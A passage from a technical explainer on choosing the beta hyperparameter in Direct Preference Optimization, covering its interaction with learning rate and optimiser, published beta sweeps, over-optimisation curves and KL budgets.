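The position of the peak depends on the learning rate. To a first approximation, one SGD step on a pair raises its margin by η·g²·beta·σ(−beta·Δ), where η is the learning rate and g measures how strongly the margin responds to changes in the weights. If progress ends when this increase falls below a noise level ε, then τ = ε/(η·g²). With ε and g unchanged, doubling the learning rate halves τ and the beta at which the peak occurs. Larger steps also bring more noise, so the real shift may be smaller. In another of Kruzhilov's experiments, which used Anthropic's Helpful and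 Harmless pairs and a learning rate five times higher, a run at beta 0.001 separated held-out pairs clearly better than a run at 0.01. So 0.001 was not in a dead zone there, although the model and data were also different.

### The HelpSteer3 sweep

The main test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and about 36,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's human preference dataset. Kruzhilov trained with plain SGD for six epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002 and varied only beta. He ran four or five random seeds for most of the values near the peak, two for most of the higher ones, and only one each for 0.2 and 0.3. The table compares the formula's margin with what he measured on held-out data.

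| Beta | Formula with τ = 0.0006 (nats) | Measured mean margin (nats) | KL divergence per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | no movement | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | no movement | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0015 | 270 | 73 | 0.61 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

Both measured columns show the rise and fall as beta decreases. KL per token rises from 0.54 at beta 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002, as the textbook predicts, but then falls to 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.04 at 0.0005. The runs at 0.0015 and 0.01 ended with nearly equal mean margins (73 and 75 nats), as the formula implies.

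The heights fit the formula less well. Near the peak, the measured mean margins are about a third of the predicted margin, and at beta 0.2 they are about half. Kruzhilov treats the formula as a ceiling for one idealised pair and expects the mean over many pairs to fall below it. Some pairs still exceed that ceiling, since one held-out pair in twenty had a margin above about 700 nats at beta 0.0025. The formula also leaves out how a training step on one pair changes the margins of others.

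Models trained in the dead zone still move away from the reference model. At beta 0.001 the model ended further from it than at 0.02, where KL per token was 0.29. Kruzhilov's figures suggest that the runs in this zone were learning, but slowly. The learning rates across a run's steps add up to about 0.91, and he estimates g at roughly 250 at the start. If the push stayed at beta/2 throughout, the margin would grow by 0.91 × 250² × beta/2, which is 14 nats at beta 0.0005 and 28 at 0.001. The measured means were 16 and 28. The close match may be partly luck, because his value of g only crudely represents the behaviour of whole batches, but it fits a simpler account in which the model learns slowly at small beta and the run ends before it has finished learning. If so, a longer run would have moved these models further.

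The sweep supports the general shape better than the particular formula. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the position of the peak and from the curve of mean margins, and got 0.00060 and 0.00064. As he notes, both estimates come from the same sweep, so comparing them checks consistency but doesn't test the formula on new data. The paper is a preprint by a single author. All its runs train models of 4 billion parameters or fewer with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. It is unknown whether the curve looks the same for large models with all weights trained.

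Most users set beta well above the range where a larger beta fails to keep the model closer to the reference model. In this sweep, KL divergence from the reference model peaked at a beta between 0.0025 and 0.003, far below the common default of 0.1, and above that peak a larger beta did keep the model closer. The peak is also a poor target, because users seldom want to move the model as far as possible. At the peak's 1.00 nats per token, a 200-token response accumulates 200 nats of KL divergence, while picking the best of 60,000 samples amounts to only about 10.

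### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on beta and the margin Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 nats at beta 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at beta 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. Two runs with different betas can therefore have the same loss curve but produce quite different models.

Kruzhilov ran such a pair on UltraFeedback, again with Qwen3-4B and SGD. One run used beta 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used beta 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.0005, so both had the same product of beta and learning rate. The figures are means over four seeds after six epochs.

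| | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token (nats) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 41.5% | 61.4% |
| IFEval, strict, whole prompts | 78.2% | 79.8% |

From the first epoch on, the validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005, but the KL divergence at beta 0.01 was 2.9 to 4.1 times as high. The beta 0.01 run also scored about 14 points lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and slightly lower on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, replaced the usual GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval judge, so these win rates are comparable with each other but not with published ones. The 14-point gap is large compared with the spread between seeds, which is one or two points.

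Kruzhilov uses the gradient to explain the coincidence. Since the product of beta and learning rate is the same in both runs, their margins should at first grow at about the same speed. The run with the larger beta turns the same margin into a larger beta·Δ, so its loss falls faster. After half an epoch its loss was 0.566, against 0.573 for the other run. Its gradient then shrinks, and the other run catches up in beta·Δ by growing a larger margin.

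Matching the product of beta and learning rate does not guarantee matching losses, but in every comparison the loss was a poor indicator of the distance from the reference model. In a pair of runs on HelpSteer3, the losses again nearly matched, while the final KL divergences differed about tenfold. With a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, the KL divergences differed by a factor of 6 to 8. On the noisier Helpful and Harmless data, the losses differed by up to 0.03 and the training curves stayed apart. Each of these three comparisons used a single seed.

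Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss in a beta sweep therefore means comparing losses whose scale changes with beta. With the margin held at 100 nats, the loss is 0.313 at beta 0.01 and 0.644 at beta 0.001, close to an untrained model's loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A small beta keeps the loss near ln 2 however far the model has moved. In one set of HelpSteer3 runs, the standard validation loss was lowest at beta 0.015, the run that separated the pairs least. At beta zero the loss was exactly ln 2, although the model had learned aggressively.

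Beta is constant within a single run, so a falling loss shows progress, but small values of beta make that progress harder to see. At beta 0.001, the loss falls by only 0.05 while the margin grows from zero to 100 nats. Together AI's *preference fine tuning* documentation describes an option to end a DPO run automatically when the validation loss levels off. With such a small beta, a rule that requires a fixed amount of improvement could end the run while the model is still changing. Together AI also reports KL divergence from the reference model during training, which is comparable across values of beta.

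To compare runs, Kruzhilov scores each model with −ln σ(s), where s is the model's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The formula uses neither beta nor a reference model, so the score has the same meaning in every run, but it measures separation rather than quality. On HelpSteer3, the score was best at beta values of 0.0025 and 0.003, where the KL divergence was greatest. The UltraFeedback model that moved further from its reference lost by 14 points, so choosing beta by this score would also be rash. Deciding which run is better requires evaluating the responses themselves.

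### A loss normalised by beta

If beta enters the gradient as an unwanted multiplier, one can divide it out. Kruzhilov subtracts ln 2 from the DPO loss and divides the result by beta:

normalised loss = (1/beta) · ln( (1 + e^(−beta·Δ)) / 2 ).

Subtracting a constant from the loss and dividing it by a positive number do not change the optimum. The gradient with respect to the margin becomes −σ(−beta·Δ), which starts at −1/2 for any beta. Beta now controls only how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. If training stops under the same kind of rule, when σ(−beta·Δ) = τ, the final margin is (1/beta)·ln((1 − τ)/τ). This margin grows steadily as beta falls, without a dead zone or a peak, so the textbook reading holds again, at least in this model of when training stops.

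To reproduce a standard SGD run with the normalised loss, one must shrink the learning rate by the factor that has left the gradient:

lr_norm = beta · lr_standard.

A standard run at beta 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0002 thus corresponds to a normalised run at a learning rate of 0.000002. The rule gives 0.00001 for both UltraFeedback runs, so although they differ in beta and learning rate in the standard notation, they differ only in beta in the normalised one. The run with the smaller beta moves about three times as far, which is consistent with the textbook account. The normalised training losses also differ. In a shorter, single-seed version of the experiment, they ended at −17.5 and −9.0, a ratio close to the factor of two between the betas.

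The normalised loss also still provides a training signal as beta approaches zero, whereas the standard loss does not. In the limit it becomes −Δ/2, which pushes every pair apart equally hard, however well separated the pair already is. This limit does not favour a finite margin, and Kruzhilov found that training at beta zero was less stable than at any positive value he tried. He presents it as a limiting case rather than a recommended setting.

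He claims that the normalised loss is easier to tune, because changing beta no longer also changes the step size. He does not claim that it trains better models than a retuned standard loss. His comparisons test whether the two losses give equivalent results under the learning-rate rule, and they roughly do. On HelpSteer3, with eight seeds each, the length-controlled win rate was 54.7% for the standard loss and 55.5% for the normalised one. No difference on AlpacaEval 2 or IFEval was statistically significant, though eight seeds are too few to rule out a small effect.

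### What AdamW hides

Most developers train language models with AdamW, and there beta's effect on the step size largely disappears. Apart from weight decay, an AdamW step is η·m/(√v + ε), with m and v the running averages of the gradient and of its square. (This ε is a setting of the optimiser, unrelated to the noise level above.) If beta multiplies every gradient, it multiplies both m and √v. Writing m′ and v′ for the same averages with beta taken out, the step is

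η · beta·m′ / (beta·√v′ + ε) = η · m′ / (√v′ + ε/beta).

Beta cancels out of the step as long as ε/beta is small compared with √v′. When beta equals ε/√v′, the step is half its normal size. When beta is far below that value, the step shrinks in proportion to beta, as it does with SGD.

Kruzhilov estimates that, with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the threshold for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback starts at about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ and falls to 4 × 10⁻⁸ by the end of training as the gradients grow. For Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model of a different design, it starts at about 10⁻⁵ on the Helpful and Harmless data. Beta values between 0.01 and 0.2 are thousands of times higher, which is presumably why few people have noticed the effect. A larger ε raises the threshold in proportion, and clipping large gradients can raise it too.

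In an AdamW experiment on UltraFeedback, models trained at betas of 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ stayed close to the reference model with their loss near ln 2, while one trained at 0.001 clearly learned. So the failure does return at extremely small betas, but the threshold does not fully explain it. At a beta of 10⁻⁶, the threshold implies steps of about 60% of the normal size at the start and nearly the full size by the end, yet the model hardly moved. This may be partly because the estimate is an average over 33 million trained weights, and the steps for weights with unusually small gradients shrink more than the average.

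AdamW cancels a factor common to all gradients but leaves the relative influence of the pairs in a batch unchanged. At beta 0.1, a pair with a margin of zero has over ten times the weight in the gradient of a pair whose margin has already reached 30 nats. At beta 0.01, it has only 17% more. Training with a low beta therefore keeps widening margins that are already large, while a high beta concentrates training on pairs the model hasn't yet separated. As a result, a low beta can move the model further even when beta no longer affects the overall step size, which agrees with the textbook reading.

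The learning-rate rule for the normalised loss applies to SGD for the same reason. Under AdamW, dividing the loss by beta has almost no effect at ordinary values of beta, so the learning rate should stay roughly the same. Multiplying the learning rate by a beta of 0.1 would make the steps ten times smaller.

### Why guides contradict each other

Guides for practitioners have disagreed about the effect of raising beta. Together AI tells customers that a lower beta lets the model update more aggressively and a higher one keeps it closer to the reference model. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* guide likewise calls a higher beta "more conservative". But a guide in the Substack newsletter cameronrwolfe stated that higher values update the model "more aggressively". When a reader objected that a higher beta penalises divergence more, the author agreed and reversed the claim.

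The original sentence referred to the KL penalty and was wrong about it, but it does describe the first steps of an SGD run, when the push is beta/2. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account. It covers models trained to detect paraphrases, with the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong label as the rejected one. It attributes its results to a small beta weakening the preference signal and a large beta risking overly aggressive updates. A beta of 0.2 worked best, but the differences were modest and the sweep used the learning rate that had worked best at 0.2, so the results are weak evidence for either direction.

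OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) gives a reason for the conservative reading. It says a larger beta makes the sigmoid saturate at smaller differences in log-probability, which yields smaller weight updates. That is true once the margin has grown, but at a margin of zero a larger beta gives a larger gradient. How much this matters depends on which betas are compared. OpenAI allows betas from 0 to 2, and the gradient at beta 2 falls below the gradient at beta 0.1 once the margin exceeds about 2 nats. A long response can reach that margin early in training, so OpenAI's account holds for most of such a run. For betas of 0.002 and 0.001, the gradients cross at a margin of about 880 nats, far above the highest mean margin in the HelpSteer3 sweep (152 nats).

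The same ambiguity appears in the design of methods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how β-DPO gives a larger beta to data in which the two responses differ widely in reward, to restrain updates that would otherwise be too aggressive. He et al. also give a larger beta to pairs with a wide gap, as judged by other language models, but to make those pairs count for more. They expect smaller values to anchor the model more tightly to the reference model. Their betas range from 0.03 to 0.3. A pair with a beta of 0.3 gets a stronger push than one with a beta of 0.03 until the margins reach about 10 nats, and a weaker push after that. AdamW would not remove this difference, because it arises between pairs in the same batch. The two rationales therefore describe different stages of training, and which one matters more depends on how large the margins become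 before the run ends.

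## What have experiments that vary beta found?

Most published sweeps of beta find that quality improves as beta falls to a certain value, then gets worse, sometimes abruptly, as beta falls further. The best value ranges from about 0.01 to 1, depending on the model, the reference model, the data and the measure of quality. As far as the papers show, the sweeps vary beta but keep the learning rate fixed, so each finds the best beta for only one learning rate.

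### Chat models and the lower limit of beta

Liu and colleagues trained their Mistral and Tulu models for up to three epochs on UltraFeedback and scored them on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction. They repeated the sweep on the smaller Qwen2 1.5B. They followed the Zephyr training recipe and don't mention changing the learning rate with beta.

| Beta | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
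| Before DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% | 4.82% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% | 4.75% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% | 5.00% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% | 5.89% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% | 4.91% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | degenerate | 5.52% |
| 0.001 | not tried | not tried | degenerate |

The best values of beta for Zephyr and Tulu 2 were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 their developers had used, but there was little room to go lower. At 0.01, Tulu 2 scored worse than before training, and at 0.005 it no longer produced usable text.

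The scores are of historical interest, and the exact position of each peak is uncertain. If each of the roughly 800 comparisons counts as an independent win or loss, a score of 16% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The sweep therefore can't establish whether a beta of 0.02 or 0.01 is better on Mistral, and most of the variation in the Qwen column could be noise, but the collapse at the smallest betas is much clearer.

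Mistral's own probabilities ranked held-out pairs most accurately at a beta of 0.005, where its AlpacaEval score had already dropped by almost four points, so ranking accuracy did not reveal the decline. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the few tokens whose probabilities had changed far more than the rest. A fall of 10 in log-probability, for example, makes a token about 22,000 times less probable.

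Among common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its response, lost the most probability. A smaller beta suppressed it more, and responses became longer. At beta 0.01, Mistral's responses were 75% longer than before training. Liu and colleagues think these extreme changes partly explain the collapse, because a constraint on the probability of a whole response does not prevent them. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by protecting the end-of-sequence token and lowering beta again.

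### The over-optimisation curve

A decline at small beta is what one would expect from over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the gold score in their experiments, using the distance d = √KL from the starting model:

gain in gold score = d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

gain in gold score = d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy reward model, not on beta. The first formula peaks at log d = a/b − 1. At k times that distance, the gain is k·(1 − log k) times its maximum, whatever a and b are. A run that stops at a quarter of the best KL divergence (k = ½) therefore gets 85% of the possible gain, while one that continues to four times the best KL (k = 2) keeps 61%. For best-of-n, the corresponding figures are 75% and zero. If the curves hold, overshooting the best KL by a given factor loses more of the gain than undershooting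 it by the same factor.

Gao and colleagues also varied the coefficient of the KL penalty, which is beta in its original role. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence a run reached. A stronger penalty made the score level off earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that it would follow the same curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is zero once beta·Δ reaches 1. For each loss, they tried seven values of beta and trained for one epoch at a fixed learning rate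 of 0.0000005. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset.

Smaller values of beta led to higher KL divergence from the reference model. For all three losses, win rates rose at first and then fell as KL divergence increased. The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences than the others at the same values of beta and began to deteriorate almost immediately.

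This dependence on size is compatible with the findings of Gao and colleagues. They found that the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, but they kept the reward model the same size. In DPO the language model is also the reward model, so a smaller language model means a smaller reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models led to lower gold scores.

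IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same beta and was less prone to over-optimisation, showing hardly any with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Part of this difference comes from the scale of beta. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues used, the IPO loss is lowest at beta·Δ = 1, where DPO's gradient with respect to the margin is still more than half its initial size. DPO can therefore move the model further from the reference model at the same beta.

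In most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with small betas, quality peaked less than a quarter of the way through the first epoch, then fell while KL kept rising. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate took 150 steps to warm up to its full value. Because the peak came so early, the best beta must depend heavily on how long a run lasts.

The evidence for the hump is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL, but a parabola in √KL did about as well. These two curves differ in how fast quality falls after the peak. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so any single run is weak evidence. But the hump appeared with every loss at more than one model size, and again for DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2 2B with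 Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that, within a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward during training predicted the win rate. In their sweep, Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at each beta, which may therefore not have been the checkpoint with the best responses.

The probability of the preferred response was more informative. Win rates rose while training made preferred summaries somewhat less probable, then fell once their probability had dropped a lot. This drop, called likelihood displacement, is evidently not always harmful, at least for summaries.

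### A better reference model favours a larger beta

In these sweeps the reference model was the starting model, so a large beta kept the trained model close to the model that training was meant to improve. Liu and colleagues tested a stronger reference model with betas of 0.005, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

| Trained model | Reference model | Reference model's own score | Best beta | Score after training |
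|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | itself | 7.57% | 0.01 | 16.25% |
| Mistral 7B | its own DPO-trained version | 16.24% | 1 | 16.75% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55% | 1 | 20.25% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40% | 0.01 | 15.37% |
| Tulu 2 7B | itself | 8.50% | 0.02 | 10.46% |
| Tulu 2 7B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40% | 1 | 11.17% |
| Tulu 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55% | 1 | 7.85% |

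In three of the five cases with a different reference model, the score beat the best result with the model as its own reference, and the best beta was 1. For Mistral, this beta is a hundred times the best value when the model was its own reference, with the same data and starting model. The loss function may explain this. When the reference is a better model, a margin of zero means that the trained model already separates the two responses as strongly as the reference does. With a large beta, the loss does little to widen the margin much beyond that point, so the trained model catches up with the reference and goes little further. Consistent with this, Mistral scored 20.25%, close to its reference's 20.55%.

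A strong reference model was not enough on its own. With the Mistral reference, Tulu stayed below its starting score of 8.50% at every beta tested, and it degenerated at betas of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model must also be related to the model being trained, since the Mistral model did best with a Mistral reference and Tulu, which derives from Llama 2, did best with a Llama 3 reference. Two model families are limited evidence for a general rule, but the results do show that a recommended beta is of little use unless the reference model is also named.

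Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) offer a similar explanation for their results in *SimPO*, which proposes a direct alignment method of the same name that uses no reference model. They plot curves for SimPO and DPO on a Mistral 7B model with an initial AlpacaEval score of 8.4%. Raising beta lowered the KL divergence under both methods, and more sharply under DPO. Smaller betas gave better win rates despite the higher KL. Meng and colleagues attribute the better win rates to the weakness of the reference model. They do not mention retuning the learning rate for each beta when they discuss these curves.

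Meng and colleagues add in a footnote that a large beta, such as 10, worked better in some settings, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, which started at 26.0%. That fits the pattern, but they do not say whether they mean DPO or SimPO, whose beta multiplies length-normalised log-probabilities and so has a different scale. Their KL values should also be read cautiously, because they measured KL on preferred responses from held-out data instead of the trained model's own responses. The two measurements can diverge when a model moves probability to text that resembles neither response in a pair.

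### Translation: the best beta depends on the measure

The sweeps described so far all used another language model to judge open-ended text. Translation has several established automatic measures, which can disagree about the same model. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used DPO to improve BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters.

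Yang and colleagues created their preference pairs automatically. The model produced eight English translations of each Chinese sentence, and BLEURT, a neural network that rates how well one text conveys the meaning of another, compared each translation with the whole set. They ranked the translations by their average agreement with the others and formed pairs from this ranking. They trained for one epoch at a fixed learning rate of 0.0000005, and beta was the only DPO setting they tuned.

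They scored the trained models with BLEURT, COMET and BLEU. BLEURT and COMET are neural measures, and BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one.

| Beta | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

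BLEURT was highest at a beta of 0.3. BLEU and COMET were still rising at 0.9, the highest beta tested, so the best beta for both is 0.9 or higher. At 0.1, the usual default for DPO, BLEURT was 4.2 points above the untrained model's score, while BLEU had fallen by 40%. Yang and colleagues noticed that small betas led to repetitive translations, which BLEU and COMET penalise heavily.

The measures disagree because BLEURT was used to rank the training pairs, and so serves as the proxy reward, while COMET and BLEU were not used in training. Judged by BLEURT alone, weak regularisation looks successful. Yang and colleagues used a beta of 0.7 for most of their main results, where COMET was above its initial value and BLEU had not fallen. At 0.9 all three measures were above their initial values, so the choice between 0.7 and 0.9 depends on how much weight BLEURT deserves. They had no human ratings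 of these translations to settle it, although they cite earlier work in which selecting translations by BLEURT improved quality as judged by people.

### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Later sweeps have mostly been small checks inside papers that propose a new method. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) presents Selective-DPO, which computes the DPO loss on only the 40% of tokens where the reference and trained models differ most in the desired direction. The sweep trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 80,000 preference pairs, with a 10-billion-parameter reference model. It used two benchmarks, Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult user queries, and MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversations out of 10.

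| Beta | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 7.06 |
| 0.05 | 19.7% | 7.19 |
| 0.02 | 21.8% | 7.28 |
| 0.01 | 22.5% | 7.34 |
| 0.001 | 18.6% | 7.15 |

Scores on both benchmarks peak at a beta of 0.01, although the difference from 0.02 is too small to be meaningful. Even with the worst beta, the trained model's win rate was well above its starting value of 12.1%. The result doesn't fit the pattern of stronger reference models working best with a beta of 1, but Selective-DPO also uses the reference model to choose tokens, which changes the reference model's role. Dong does not report retuning the learning rate for each beta and does not name the models, so others cannot repeat the sweep.

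In online training, the model generates new responses as it trains and learns from judgements of them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus to the DPO objective that encourages the model to explore responses unlike those already compared. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge, and tried three values of beta. When they changed beta, they also changed the weight of the bonus to keep the product of the two constant, but they do not mention adjusting the learning rate.

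| Beta | Win rate | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 63.06% | 77.28% |
| 0.03 | 92.8% | 63.23% | 78.39% |
| 0.01 | 92.1% | 63.09% | 77.80% |

The middle value is best in every column, but the differences are small. In the paper's main experiment, this method at 0.03 had a reported spread of about 0.4 points on each measure, which is at least as large as the differences on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and most of the differences in win rate.

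Online training may be less sensitive to beta because the model's current responses are judged in each round, including any faults that have developed during training. However, the win rates are weak evidence for this because the same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses. A model that had learned to exploit that reward model would still have scored well.

### Side effects

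MMLU and GSM8K are more independent checks, since neither depends on the reward model. Before preference training, the model scored 62.61% on MMLU and 71.77% on GSM8K. Preference training raised both scores at every beta Zhang and colleagues tested, from 0.01 to 0.1. They did not test the very small betas at which Tulu and Qwen broke down.

Response length is the side effect with the most evidence. Liu and colleagues found longer responses at smaller betas. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a response's implicit reward was explained by its length alone. Length explained more in small models than in large ones, and more when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget learns the simplest feature of the data first, which in human preference data is often length. The two findings are compatible because a model trained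 with a large beta changes less overall, but length may account for more of that change.

They also tried a version of DPO with a length penalty. It raised length-corrected win rates, but at low KL the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one. Quality still declined at high KL, so length is not the only thing that a model over-optimises.

A toy experiment in the same paper concerns text outside the training data. A small network learned to choose paths through a tree from a single preference between two paths, with beta at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. DPO, IPO and SLiC tended to shift a substantial share of the probability to paths absent from the data at all three values, so even a fiftyfold increase in beta did not prevent the shift. However, results for DPO varied considerably between repetitions, and training on one preference is an extreme case.

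These sweeps did not test how beta affects safety, refusals, diversity or calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). For diversity at least, theory clearly predicts that lowering beta should reduce it, because probability becomes concentrated on the majority's favourite response. Testing this would only require sampling several responses per prompt from the models already trained at each beta.

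### Why the best beta moves

Betas at either end of the range give poor results. At high beta the model stays close to its reference and improves little, while at low beta it moves too far from it, suppressing the token that ends a response, repeating itself or exploiting flaws in the preference signal. In the sweep on HelpSteer3 with plain SGD, however, the smallest betas barely moved the model. That does not explain the declines in the summary experiments, which used RMSProp. Like AdamW, RMSProp divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, and KL divergence rose as beta fell in those runs.

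The best beta is the point at which moving further from the reference model would do more harm than good, which depends on the strength of the reference model, the size of the language model and the measure of quality. A weak reference model leaves more to gain from moving away. A small language model is also a poor implicit reward model, so it can't follow its training signal as far before quality drops. A score close to the training signal, as BLEURT was, is slow to reflect the harm.

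The learning rate and the length of training affect which beta works best, because KL divergence grows during a run. At a small beta, the 6.9-billion-parameter summariser was good after a quarter of an epoch and worse by the end. Someone who evaluated only the final models would have rejected that beta, but might have chosen it if training had stopped after 180 steps. Lowering the learning rate would probably have a similar effect to stopping early, since the model would change less in the same number of steps. For the same reason, the finding that a beta of 0.01 beats 0.1 on Mistral 7B may not hold at a higher learning rate, where the model could change too much at 0.01 and do better at 0.1.

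## How can beta be chosen, adapted or changed after training?

Most people start with a beta of 0.1. Wu and colleagues call it the typical setting, and it was an untuned default in the original DPO paper. Two later papers on 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models trained on UltraFeedback suggest 0.01 instead. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) fixed beta at 0.01 because Meng and colleagues had reported it as the best value for DPO in the same set-up, and they used part of their own search to tune the learning rate. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) listed 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as the values to search. On their Mistral 7B model, only 0.01 did fairly well on MT-Bench. Some other values left the model below its starting score, although the training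 curves and validation results looked much the same.

A beta value taken from earlier work may not suit a new model, dataset or learning rate, and a sweep requires a full training run for each value. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to derive a suitable beta from the data, change the regularisation strength after a single run, adjust beta during training, or do without it.

### Setting the KL budget from the amount of data

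A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad and colleagues work out how much more in a deliberately simple model. It has many possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons, then picks a response under a KL budget of K nats, measured from a model that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain over that model is at most

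σ · √( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ).

The divergence budget and the data each limit the achievable gain. Choosing the best of N random responses uses roughly log N nats, and the best of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so a budget of K nats allows a gain of about σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the learner has no information about the others. Once K exceeds log(pM), extra divergence cannot raise the achievable gain, and it may lead the policy to exploit errors in the learned reward. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that reach the bound up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels.

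If every response suits the prompt (p = 1), 600 comparisons support a budget of 7.1 nats and 300,000 support 13.3. Each doubling of the data adds about 0.69 nats. A smaller p lowers the budget but hardly changes the amount added per doubling, as long as pM is large. Since p is a stylised quantity that developers cannot easily measure, the law is a better guide to how the budget should grow with the data than to how large it should be.

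The paper does not convert the KL budget into a beta, but the same normal distribution can be used to do so. The optimum for a KL coefficient of beta has a KL divergence of σ²/(2·beta²), so a budget of K corresponds to beta = σ/√(2K). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons then lowers beta by only 27%. The theory behind χPO sets beta in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so the same increase would lower it by a factor of 22. The two results need not agree, because χPO's beta multiplies a different penalty and its theory is for the worst case.

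Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and sampled 600 responses to each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, labelled 300 pairs of responses per prompt. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, trained proxy reward models on the labelled pairs, and tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N selection reached at any N up to 8,192, or about 8 nats.

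With a proxy of 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The returns to data therefore diminish very quickly. The evidence for taking the square root of log M is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted significantly better only with the larger proxies and clean labels. These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice to let K grow like log M rests on the theory.

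The experiments covered only best-of-N selection and policy tilting, which reweights sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, so it is an inference that the results apply to DPO. A budget of 13 nats would also be hard to apply to a DPO run. Some of Kruzhilov's models moved more than 100 nats over a 200-token response, and presumably most of that movement is not efficient selection for reward.

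### Changing the strength after training

A developer who has trained one model can estimate what other betas would have given. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) starts from the formula for the optimum, in which the reference model's probabilities are multiplied by exp(r/beta). Replacing beta with beta/λ raises this factor to the power λ. Up to a constant, the factor is also the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. Substituting that ratio removes the unknown reward:

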